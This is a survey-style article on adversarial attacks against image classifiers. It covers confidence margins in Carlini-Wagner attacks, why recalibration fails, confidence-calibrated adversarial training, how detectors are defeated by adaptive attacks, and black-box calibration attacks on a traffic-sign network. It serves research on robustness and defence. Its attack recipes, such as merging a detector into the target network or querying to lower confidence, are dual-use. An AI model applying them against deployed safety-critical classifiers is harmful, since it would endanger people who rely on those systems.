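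Training on attacked images reduced the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the remaining errors still had an average confidence of 81.4%. Ensembling, which was the best method against blur and noise in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, helped very little here. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks mislabelled 91.1% of the digits when the attack targeted all twelve, and 87.9% when it targeted only one.

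The RBF network shows that a classifier can be fooled without being confident. Its confidence averaged 60.6% on unaltered digits but only 1.2% on its wrong answers, so a threshold of 30% would have caught at least 96% of the errors. But RBF units generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deeper networks with similar properties, the ones that resisted attack fit even their training data poorly. The attack was also a single step that did not aim for high confidence, so the result doesn't show how the RBF network would fare against an attack that did.

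### Unrecognisable images

An attacker can create an adversarial image without starting from a photograph. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) did this with an evolutionary algorithm, which changed images at random, submitted them to a classifier and kept the image with the highest confidence so far for each class. The algorithm used only the classifier's output scores, so a black-box attacker who can see those scores can run the same search.

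On handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced images that looked like static but that the classifier labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations of changing pixels independently, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. Nguyen and colleagues then used a second encoding, in which a small formula sets each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical, repeating patterns. After 5,000 generations, the median was 88.11%, similar to the classifier's confidence on natural photographs.

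Many of the patterned images contained a fragment of the object they imitated, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, or a starfish's orange against blue water. Some repeated the fragment many times, and when the researchers removed the extra copies, the classifier's confidence often dropped a little. They concluded that the classifier had learned local features more than the overall structure of objects. Patterned images imitating cats and dogs received lower confidence than most. The researchers suggested one possible explanation: ImageNet has many breeds, so a pattern that suits one breed also raises the logits of similar breeds, and softmax divides the probability among them.

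Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. The retrained digit classifiers recognised the old fooling images, but the algorithm found new ones, even after many rounds of retraining.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that such a long search is often unnecessary. Their maxout network assigned some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98.35% of random noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. For CIFAR-10, they started with noise and took one gradient step towards a chosen class. On average, 75.3% of attempts reached a confidence of at least 50% in that class, ranging from 24.7% for aeroplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks.

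### Confidence as a setting of the attack

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same fixed amount, even if a smaller step would have changed the label. An attack can instead look for the smallest sufficient change, as does *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b and a decision boundary at zero, the shortest route to the boundary runs straight along the weights:

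r = −f(x) × w / ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For a neural network, DeepFool approximates the boundary by a flat surface, steps to it, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. Because the steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02 to cross it.

In the linear case, this leaves the score at −0.02 times its original value. An image that the classifier labelled correctly with a lead of 3 and a confidence of 0.95 ends up with a lead of 0.06 for the wrong label and a confidence of 0.515, which even a threshold of 0.6 would reject. On GoogLeNet, the average DeepFool change was 0.19% of the image's length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values). The fast gradient sign method needed 4.7%, about 25 times as much, to fool the network on 90% of the images.

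Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the confidence of the wrong label into a setting. Their attack chooses a target label t and searches for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The first term is the squared length of the change. Zᵢ is the logit of label i, so the inner difference is the amount by which the strongest other label leads the target. This difference starts positive and becomes negative once the target is ahead. The margin κ limits how far f can fall. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack tests a series of values to find a small one at which it still succeeds.

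In the earlier stop-sign example, the logits are 3, 1 and 0. If the target is the speed-limit sign, f starts at 3 − 1 = 2. When the logits reach 1.9, 2.0 and 0, the target leads by 0.1. With κ = 0, f is then at its minimum and any further change only adds to the first term, so the search settles there with a confidence of 0.49. With κ = 5, f is −0.1 and can still fall to −5, so the search continues until the logits are, for example, 1, 6 and 0, which gives a confidence of 0.99.

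Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of the objective function f and found that the choice affected the size of the change to the image by up to a factor of three. The usual training loss did worst. It depends on the softmax probabilities, which barely change with the pixels while the network is confident in the right label, then change sharply near the decision boundary. Logits change much more evenly. Along the straight line from the original image to the attacked one, the target class's logit rose almost linearly.

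Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 in their main experiments because they wanted the smallest changes. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes this as the default, which generally gives examples close to the decision boundary. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) tested an attack designed to evade its own detector. With κ = 0, the attack got past the detector but failed a confidence check, so the researchers raised κ to 5. None of the resulting examples got past the detector. A confidence check may therefore be useful alongside a different test, although this result covers only one detector and one attack.

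### The cost of a larger margin

A larger lead requires a larger change to the image. In a linear classifier with two labels, the size of the change to the image is proportional to the change in the lead. If the correct label leads by 4, that lead must fall by 4 units for the image to reach the boundary. Reaching a confidence of 0.9 in the wrong label takes another 2.2 units, so the total change is 55% larger than the change needed to reach the boundary. Reaching 0.982, the original confidence in the correct label, takes twice the change needed to reach the boundary.

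Networks with more labels need a larger lead for the same confidence. If the target leads every other label by at least κ, its confidence among K labels is at least 1 / (1 + (K − 1) × e^(−κ)). The table gives this minimum for ten labels. It also gives the average length of the change made by Carlini and Wagner's attack, which Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) measured in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*.

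| Margin κ | Minimum confidence, ten labels | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.332 | 1.586 | 1.377 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.510 | 1.906 | 1.765 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.705 | 2.212 | 2.127 |
| 20 | above 0.9999999 | 1.153 | 2.844 | 3.402 |

Raising the margin κ from 0 to 5 made the change to the image 54% larger on CIFAR-10, 20% larger on MNIST and 28% larger on traffic signs. Because the traffic-sign data have 43 classes, a margin of 5 guarantees a confidence of only 0.78, while a margin of 10 guarantees 0.998. Raising the margin to 10 made the change 54% larger. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each value typically changed by about 10 brightness levels out of 255 instead of 6. The attack succeeded on nearly every image at all four margins.

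Zhou and colleagues write that the changes were noticeable even at κ = 0 and that image quality dropped significantly as κ rose, whereas Carlini and Wagner found their smallest changes to CIFAR-10 images impossible to see. A person comparing the original and altered images might therefore notice a high-margin attack, but in a moving car nobody inspects the camera frames before the planner uses them.

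The larger change also makes the attack more reliable. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a slight further change to an image attacked at κ = 0 may undo the misclassification. Small changes to the network can do the same. When Zhou and colleagues added a little random noise to the weights of a CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy on images attacked at κ = 0 rose from nearly zero by up to 69.7 percentage points, but the benefit disappeared at higher margins.

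A high margin also helps an attacker who doesn't know the target network and has to work through a substitute, even if the target has no confidence threshold. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the data, attacked one and tried the altered images on the other. The success rate rose steadily with the margin κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20.

A margin that is too high can reveal an attack. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) uses thresholds on the logits to detect what it calls over-optimised examples. An attacker who expects this check can choose a smaller κ, so that the wrong label scores about as high as correct labels usually do.

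### Why recalibration does not help

Temperature scaling, a simple correction for overconfidence on ordinary images, doesn't solve the problem for adversarial images. With two labels, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is the lead of the winning logit and T is the temperature. A larger lead gives a higher confidence at any temperature. The table compares an attacked image with one classified correctly and one misclassified without an attack.

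| Image | Lead | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, wrong label | 6 | 0.998 | 0.953 |
| Unaltered, correct label | 4 | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| Unaltered, wrong label | 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 |

The scores rank in the same order in both columns, so any threshold that rejects the attacked image also rejects the correct answer. If the threshold stays at 0.9, recalibration gives a worse result in this example, because the system accepts both the attacked image and the correct answer at temperature 1 but only the attacked image at temperature 2. Doubling the temperature raises the lead needed for acceptance from 2.2 to 4.4, which an attacker can meet by choosing a larger margin. Recalibration still lowers the score of the ordinary error, as intended.

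With more than two labels, temperature scaling can slightly change the order of images by confidence, as shown earlier, but this gives little protection. Suppose an attacked image has a lead of 5 over two equal rivals, and a correct answer has a lead of 4 over one rival, with the third label far behind. At temperature 1, the attacked image scores 0.987 and the correct answer 0.982. At temperature 2, the scores are 0.859 and 0.881, so a threshold of 0.87 would separate them. But if the attacker raises the lead to 5.5, the attacked image scores higher at both temperatures.

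Carlini and Wagner's test of defensive distillation supports the point that a temperature changes scores without making a network harder to attack. In this defence, a network learns from another network's probabilities at a high temperature and then runs at temperature 1. Training at a temperature of 100 made the logits roughly 100 times larger, and nearly every answer had a confidence indistinguishable from 1. Older attacks failed because the slopes they relied on were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. Carlini and Wagner's attack works on the logits and succeeded on every image. For training temperatures from 1 to 100, they found practically no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the image change needed to fool the network.

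Calibration is also an average over the images a classifier is expected to receive, which do not include attacked images. Fitting the temperature on attacked images instead would not solve the problem. The CIFAR-10 network of Goodfellow and colleagues was right on about 13% of attacked images, but its wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.966. If the remaining confidence is split equally among the other nine labels, lowering 0.966 to 0.13 requires a temperature of about 20. At that temperature, a correct answer's score of 0.999 would fall to 0.15. The scores would match the accuracy under attack, but they would be useless on ordinary images, and attacked images would still score nearly as high as correct answers.

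### Recent networks

Ordinary training still produces classifiers with this weakness. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi et al., 2025) shows a photograph of a Samoyed that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels correctly with a confidence of 0.401. After each pixel value is changed by at most 0.03, the network labels the photograph "Eskimo" with a confidence of 0.76. A confidence threshold of 0.5 would reject the correct label and accept the wrong one, as a threshold of 0.9 did with the panda.

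Cheng and colleagues also attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with many small gradient steps. With changes of at most 0.02, average confidence on the attacked images exceeded accuracy by 85 percentage points, so confidence must have averaged at least 85% and accuracy must have been at most 15%. Random noise of the same size had far less effect. The preprint is unfinished, with empty results tables, so its figures are best treated as illustrations. Both networks are versions of a 2015 design, and their results may not carry over to larger, newer classifiers.

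However, newer designs are still vulnerable to attacks on confidence. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) manipulated the confidence scores of vision transformers and convolutional networks without changing the predicted labels. They found that existing defences and recalibration methods had significant limitations.

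## Training classifiers to be unsure of attacked images

Rescaling the scores doesn't stop attacks from causing confident errors, but developers can train the network to label attacked images correctly, or to assign them confidence low enough for a threshold to reject them. Rejection seems easier because the network doesn't have to identify what the image shows, though researchers disagree about how much easier it is.

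### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a one-step attack. The version that became standard, from Madry and colleagues, uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and after each one moves any pixel value that has strayed too far back to within ε of its original value. Training then looks for the weights w that solve

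min over w of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y; w) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, J is the training penalty, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to withstand it.

The penalty is lowest when the network gives the correct label a confidence near 1 everywhere within the attack's range. Training sets no requirement beyond that range, and in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) suspect that this is why the protection ends so abruptly. High confidence in one label cannot extend outwards indefinitely, because it would eventually reach images of other classes. The researchers trained a network on MNIST digits to resist changes of up to 0.3. Attacks of that size caused errors on 1.7% of the digits, but attacks of up to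 0.4 caused errors on all of them.

The protection also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on these images was 8.3% after ordinary training, 19.4% after training on attacked images alone, and 16.6% when attacked images made up half of each training batch.

### The loss for confidence-calibrated training

Stutz and colleagues kept most of this procedure but changed the attack and the answer the network must learn. Half of each batch is unaltered images with their usual labels. The other half goes through four steps.

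1. Search for the change δ, with no pixel value altered by more than ε, that gives any wrong label the highest confidence. The standard attack instead lowers the confidence of the correct label, which may spread the rest over several wrong labels without taking any of them past a threshold.
2. Compute a weight λ that falls as the change grows: λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ, with ρ = 10.
3. Give the correct label a target probability of λ + (1 − λ)/K and every other label (1 − λ)/K, where K is the number of labels.
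4. Penalise the network by −Σ ỹₖ log fₖ(x + δ), where ỹₖ is the target for label k and fₖ is the confidence that the network gives it.

With ten labels and an ε of 0.03, the target probability for the correct label is 1 if the image is unaltered. It drops to 0.41 for a change of 0.003, which is less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image, and to 0.101 for a change of 0.015. At 0.03, all ten labels have a target of 0.1. If the network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01 on an image changed by the full 0.03, the penalty is 4.15. Giving every label 0.1 reduces the penalty to 2.30, the lowest possible for that target, so training pushes the network towards equal probabilities on such images.

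A network can also extend a uniform output past its training range more easily than it can extend high confidence in one label. Stutz and colleagues found that their network did so. Its confidence fell quickly along a straight line from an image of a 2 to an image of a 7 and stayed low until close to the 7, while a network with standard adversarial training remained highly confident the whole way.

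They also give a small example in which standard adversarial training has to sacrifice accuracy. The data consists of two inputs, exactly ε apart and with different labels, and one of them makes up 70% of the data. An attack can turn either input into the other, so the network has to learn both labels for the same point. The best it can do is predict the more common label for both inputs, which is wrong 30% of the time. With the new targets, the attacked copy has a uniform target instead of the opposite label, so the network can classify both inputs correctly. In general, this works if λ at distance ε is below the ratio of the rarer input's share to the more common one's, which is 0.43 here. The formula sets λ to zero at that distance.

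The word "calibrated" in the method's name can be misleading, because the training lowers the network's confidence according to how much the attack has changed the image, even if the network could still have labelled it correctly.

### Error rates at a fixed threshold

Stutz and colleagues chose the operating threshold using only unaltered images that the network classified correctly. This makes sense because nobody knows in advance which attack will come. They set aside 1,000 test images and allowed the threshold to reject at most 1% of the correctly classified ones. For their network on photographs of house numbers, this rule gave a threshold of about 0.6. They applied the same rule to every network in the comparison, so networks trained with standard adversarial training could also reject images.

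An attack then succeeds only if it produces a wrong label with confidence above the threshold. The error rate is the share of images attacked successfully, out of those with at least one permitted version that passes the threshold. It includes ordinary mistakes on unchanged images, because a permitted change can be zero. The tests combined seven attacks, several with many random restarts, and kept the most confident wrong answer found for each of 1,000 images.

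The attack used in training limited how much any pixel value could change. The table also includes attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change, the sum of all the changes or the number of altered pixels, and one that can redraw a border three pixels wide. "Standard" means adversarial training with half the images attacked, and "calibrated" means the new method.

| Attack | House numbers, standard | House numbers, calibrated | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, calibrated |
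|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change 0.03 (seen in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Largest change 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Length of change 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Sum of changes 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| Ten pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |
| No attack | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.5% | 6.7% |

The gain is largest against attacks not used in training. Standard adversarial training offers almost no protection against changes limited by length, while the calibrated network reduces the error rate to 29% on house numbers and 52% on CIFAR-10. Attacks that started from random noise got past the standard network's threshold on 75 to 86% of attempts but never got past the calibrated network's.

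These error rates are still high for any safety-critical use. On CIFAR-10, the attack used in training succeeds against the calibrated network more often than against the standard one, and doubling the size of the change makes it succeed against the calibrated network on 92% of images. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, had an error rate of only 43.5% against the attack used in training, though with a network about ten times as large. The calibrated network's clearest practical advantage is on unaltered images, where it makes less than half as many accepted errors as the standard one.

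It also did well on CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar damage, where 8.5% of its accepted answers were wrong, compared with 12.3% for ordinary training. That error rate excludes images that the threshold rejected, so a low rate would be of little use in a car whose classifier rejected every image taken in fog.

### Confidence of adversarially trained networks

Standard adversarial training also makes networks less confident, although its loss has no term that rewards low confidence. Grabinski and colleagues tested their 71 hardened networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, and each one's ordinary counterpart on unaltered images and under two attacks. The attacks were PGD, which many of the hardened networks had been trained on, and Squares, a black-box attack that tries random alterations to the image until the network's label changes.

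Under PGD, the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were more confident when wrong than when right. The adversarially trained networks were less confident even when right, and Squares hardly changed their average confidence. The table gives the AUROC for two common designs, each with and without adversarial training.

| Network | Unaltered images | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
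| 18-layer network, hardened | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Wide 28-layer network, ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Wide 28-layer network, hardened | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

An AUROC of 0.09 means that the wrong answer scored higher in 91% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A confidence threshold on such a network would reject the right answers first. Adversarial training reverses this ordering under PGD but makes it slightly worse on unaltered images.

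Squares is a weaker test than it appears. It stops when the label flips, so its errors tend to lie near the decision boundary, where confidence is low on any network. That may be why confidence exposed so many of them even on the ordinary networks. Averaged over all the CIFAR-10 networks, confidence exposed the errors from Squares almost as well without adversarial training as with it. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that the adversarially trained networks have overfitted to gradient attacks like those in their training. Also, neither attack was designed to get past a confidence threshold.

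Their calibration figures need more caution than the rankings. They report an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.67 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on unaltered images, where accuracy ranged from 76 to 96%. A network that is overconfident at every confidence level and right 95% of the time cannot have an ECE above 0.05.

### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

Besides confidence thresholds, researchers have proposed many tests for detecting attacked images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten of these tests from seven papers. Three used a neural network trained to recognise attacks. Five measured statistical differences between attacked and natural images, in the pixels or inside the network. The other two blurred the input or added randomness.

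Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. One did not know there was a detector, another knew everything about it, including its weights, and a third knew its type and how its developers had trained it but had to practise on a copy. Six of the detectors were much weaker than their developers had believed, even against the attacker who didn't know about them. The attacker with full knowledge beat all ten. Five added no protection, three made the attacker change the image slightly more, and two helped noticeably only on simple images such as digits.

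The performance of detectors that use a neural network can vary greatly with the attacker. Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh label, "adversarial", to a digit classifier, while Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell attacked digits from natural ones. When the attack did not take the detectors into account, the first caught 98.5% of attacked digits and the second 98%. On CIFAR-10, for which their developers had made no claims, catching 70% of the attacks meant rejecting 40% of natural images.

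Against Gong and colleagues' detector, the attacker has to change the classifier's label and keep the detector quiet at the same time. Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into one with an additional label, whose logit is

(detector's logit + 1) × (classifier's largest logit)

The detector's logit is positive when it classifies the image as attacked. If the classifier's largest logit is 10 and the detector's is 0.5, the additional label's logit is 15, which is the largest, so the image is rejected. If the detector's logit is −0.5, the additional label's logit is 5 and the classifier's label is kept. The attacker can run an ordinary attack on the merged network, targeting a wrong label.

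The attack on the separate detector succeeded every time, as did a direct attack on the eleven-label classifier. The average length of the change to the image rose from 2.05 without a detector to 2.26 for the eleven-label classifier and 2.31 for the separate detector. On CIFAR-10 it rose by less than 5%. Carlini and Wagner warn that the formula an attack minimizes matters a great deal, and that the obvious choice often makes a detector look much stronger than it is.

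Defenders can reply that confidence-calibrated training already takes this lesson into account. Its training attack maximises the same score the threshold checks, and Stutz and colleagues used that objective in most of their tests too. When they ran such attacks on house-number images, with changes of up to 0.03, two older detectors had error rates of 91% and 73%, compared with 39% for the calibrated network. But a failed adaptive attack is only weak evidence that a defence works unless the attack searched well enough.

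### The illusion of robustness

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily a search for adversarial examples can fail. It studies language models that classify text, including one that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Attacks on such a model replace words or characters and use the change in its confidence to tell whether a replacement helps.

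The researchers divided the model's logits by a very small temperature, which raised its average confidence to 99.98%. This didn't change its label for any possible review, so every altered review that fooled it before would still fool it. Yet its accuracy under three attacks rose from 18%, 20% and 20% to 54%, 59% and 66%. Under a fourth attack, it rose only from 31% to 38%.

Suppose the correct label leads by 4, and replacing one word reduces the lead to 3.5. At temperature 1, the confidence drops from 0.982 to 0.971, and the attack keeps the new word. At temperature 0.1, the leads are 40 and 35, and both confidences are within one part in a trillion of 1. A computer working at ordinary precision rounds both to exactly 1, so the attack detects no drop in confidence. Extremely low confidence has a similar though weaker effect. With an average confidence of 50.00007%, barely above chance,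 accuracy under the same three attacks was 21 to 32%.

Developers can also create this effect by accident. After training with a computer-vision method that rescales gradients to a fixed length, the film-review model had an average confidence of 99.97% and was 57 to 67% accurate under the three attacks. It appeared far more robust than models trained with established adversarial methods. When Raina and colleagues let the attacker choose a new temperature before searching, most of the gain disappeared. They recommend including this step in every robustness test. They also report that raising the temperature during training, instead of at test time, gave a real improvement.

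Confidence-calibrated training makes the scores nearly flat towards the edge of the attack's range, rather than rescaling them in this way, so a search that follows slopes has little to guide it there. Stutz and colleagues therefore had to strengthen their attack. They used up to 1,000 steps, whereas 200 were enough against standard adversarial training. They accepted a step only if it raised the wrong label's confidence, and found it useful to start from the unaltered image as well as from random points.

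Even so, their best single attack run on house numbers reached an error rate of only 23.6%, while all the attacks and restarts together reached 39.1%. For standard adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. They take the wide gap as a sign that their network is harder to attack, but it could also mean that many searches got stuck, in which case a better attack would find more errors. The 39.1% is therefore a lower bound, and probably a looser one than the 56.0%.

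### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) provides a way to judge claims about a detector's robustness before anyone has found an attack that defeats it. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the unaltered image correctly and, for every change of up to ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. A robust classifier must give the correct label for every such change.

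Anyone who has a detector that is robust at distance ε can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2.

1. Show the possibly altered image to the detector. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has changed a photograph of a stop sign by at most 4 brightness levels per pixel, and the detector is robust on that photograph up to 8. If the detector accepts the altered image, its label is correct, because 4 is less than 8. If the detector rejects it, the search within 4 levels must find an image the detector accepts, since the original photograph is accepted and within reach. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most 4 levels from the altered one and therefore at most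 8 from the original. Since the detector is robust up to 8 and accepts this image, its label must be "stop sign".

The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped copies but correct only one. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image whenever the classifier gives a different label to some image within ε/2 of it.

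A developer who claims a strong detector is therefore also claiming a strong classifier, and classifiers have had much more scrutiny. For each of 14 published detectors, Tramèr used the reported errors to calculate a lower bound on the share of images on which its developers claimed it was robust. He compared this bound with the share for the best robust classifier he knew of at half the distance. The table shows five of these comparisons. Distances are the length of the change to the image or, where the table gives brightness levels, the largest change to any pixel value.

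| Images | Distance ε | Claimed for the detector | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.2 (length) | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (length) | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26 levels | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 10 levels | at least 76% | 30% |

The claims made for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any known at the time, but none of the developers had mentioned this. Most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. One paper that used an adaptive attack reported good results on digits for changes of length 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large can replace a 3 with a real 8, so the detector's success means that the attack was weak.

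### Room left for rejection

The construction is far too slow to use. Its second step searches every image within ε/2 of the input, and there is no known efficient way to do that reliably with a deep network. The theorem would therefore still hold if a fast detector existed but no fast classifier matched it, so detection might turn out to be easier in practice.

Tramèr doubts that detecting attacked images is much easier than classifying them correctly. Nobody has found a way to use extra computation to make classifiers much more robust, and the evidence suggests that the limit is training data. Adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. A robust detector can be turned into a slow but robust classifier without more training data, so if data is the limit, the detector should be as hard to obtain as the classifier.

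Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated distance can succeed, fit this view. The best certified CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison was provably right on 39% of images for changes of up to 4 levels and 33% for changes of up to 8. A certified detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8 levels and 32% for changes of up to 16. The option to reject therefore almost exactly doubles the distance covered at similar accuracy, as the theorem allows. The detector is also fast enough to use in practice.

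The same comparison applies to confidence-calibrated training, and its CIFAR-10 results are believable. For changes of about 8 levels, its error rate is 68.4%, so it is robust on roughly 30% of images, well below the 79% of the best classifier at half that distance. For changes of length 2, it is robust on about 45%, while the best classifier achieved 66% at length 0.85 and 36% at 1.35. The MNIST result is harder to believe. Stutz and colleagues report an error rate of 0.3% for changes of length 3, which implies that some classifier is right on about 99% of digits at length 1.5. The nearest figure in Tramèr's comparison is 72% at length 2.1. The distances differ, so this doesn't refute the claim, but it is a good reason to try stronger attacks on that network first.

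The theorem requires a measure of distance for which two changes made in a row produce a total change no larger than the sum of their sizes. The usual measure of a sticker on a road sign, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, lacks this property, because two small stickers at opposite ends of a sign don't fit inside one sticker of their combined size. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether detecting stickers is easier than reading the sign underneath.

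Both ways of counting errors also treat rejecting an attacked image as a success. That is reasonable if a fallback can take over with little disruption. But an attacker who only wants to stop the car from relying on its camera can aim for rejection by lowering the classifier's confidence without changing the label.

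## Attacks that change the confidence and keep the label

An attacker can change a model's confidence scores without changing any of its predicted labels. Accuracy stays the same, so monitoring it won't reveal the attack, but the stages that use confidence to accept, decline or escalate answers are now using false scores. Obadinma and colleagues call this a calibration attack. One of their test sets was the German traffic-sign benchmark, which has photographs of signs in 43 classes.

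### Four attacks on a traffic-sign classifier

All four attacks search for a small change to the image that changes the confidence but not the predicted label k. The underconfidence attack minimises pₖ − max over j ≠ k of pⱼ, the gap between the probabilities of the predicted label and the runner-up. In the earlier stop-sign example, with logits of 3, 1 and 0, the attack might change the logits to 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. The label is still "stop sign", but its confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.37, close to the lowest value possible with three labels. The overconfidence attack minimises 1 − pₖ instead.

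The other two attacks combine these. The maximum miscalibration attack lowers the confidence of right answers and raises that of wrong ones, so the attacker has to know the true labels. The random attack draws a random target confidence between 1/K and 1 for each image, where K is the number of classes, and moves the score up or down towards it, which leaves scores that look plausible but mean very little.

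Obadinma and colleagues mainly used a black-box search based on Squares. The attacker changes a randomly placed square of the image, submits the result and keeps the change only if the confidence moves in the intended direction and the label stays the same. No pixel value could change by more than 0.05, about 13 brightness levels out of 255, and the search ended after at most 1,000 tries. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50, whose accuracy was 0.972 throughout.

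| Attack | Median number of queries | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.980 | 0.019 |
| Underconfidence | 103 | 0.591 | 0.396 |
| Overconfidence | 1 | 0.998 | 0.029 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 102 | 0.597 | 0.419 |
| Random | 105 | 0.599 | 0.399 |

Mean confidence was 0.980 before the attack, so fewer than a fifth of the answers can have scored below 0.9. It fell to 0.591 afterwards, so at least a third must have scored below 0.9. A vision transformer, whose mean confidence on the signs fell from 0.922 to 0.498, was just as vulnerable. In further tests on CIFAR-100, larger networks took more queries to attack but were not clearly harder to miscalibrate.

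Confidence is easier to lower than to raise. For signs that the ResNet-50 classified with a confidence of about 0.9, lowering it by ten percentage points took 12 queries on average, while raising it by the same amount took 99. Part of the difference comes from softmax. With two labels, going from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the gap between the logits by 0.8, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it by 2.4.

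These attacks alter digital images and need about a hundred outputs with confidence scores for each image, which an attacker at the roadside cannot get from a passing car. An attacker could prepare the changes on another network, but they would be less effective on the car's network. Underconfidence attacks built on a vision transformer reduced a ResNet's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 from 0.916 to 0.780 with the black-box search and to 0.729 with a gradient attack. Cheng and colleagues found that their similar attack had almost no effect on networks other than the one they built it on.

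### The ceiling on calibration error

In theory, the maximum miscalibration attack can raise the expected calibration error (ECE) of a K-class classifier with accuracy q to at most 1 − q/K.

1. Give each answer a gap: 1 − p if it is right and p if it is wrong, where p is its confidence. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel within a group of answers but never add to each other, so the ECE cannot exceed the average gap.
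2. The gap of a wrong answer is at most 1, when its confidence is 1.
3. The K probabilities add up to 1 and the predicted label has the largest, so its confidence is at least 1/K. The gap of a right answer is therefore at most 1 − 1/K.
4. A share q of the answers is right and a share 1 − q is wrong, so the average gap is at most q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K.

An attack reaches this limit if it pushes the confidence of every right answer to 1/K and of every wrong answer to 1, because the two kinds of answer then fall into separate groups and can't cancel each other out. For the traffic-sign network, the limit is 1 − 0.972/43, or 0.977. The attack reached 0.419, and Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of tries.

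The overconfidence attack has a much lower limit on an accurate network. If it raised every score to 1, the ECE would be 1 − q, which is 0.028 here and about what the attack achieved. On the vision transformer, the attack lowered the ECE from 0.040 to 0.029 because the network had been underconfident, so judged by ECE alone, it would appear to have improved the classifier.

### Needless refusals and accepted errors

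Lowering the confidence of right answers makes a system decline signs it has read correctly. This is a form of denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable without necessarily making it wrong. Suppose the ResNet-50 reads 1,000 signs under the underconfidence attack, the threshold is 0.9, and a refusal is a tenth as bad as an error. At least 350 answers fall below the threshold, and refusing them is at least as bad as making 35 errors. Accepting every answer would have led to only 28 errors, so the threshold now does more harm than good. Where people review the declined cases, Obadinma and colleagues expect the extra load to slow decisions.

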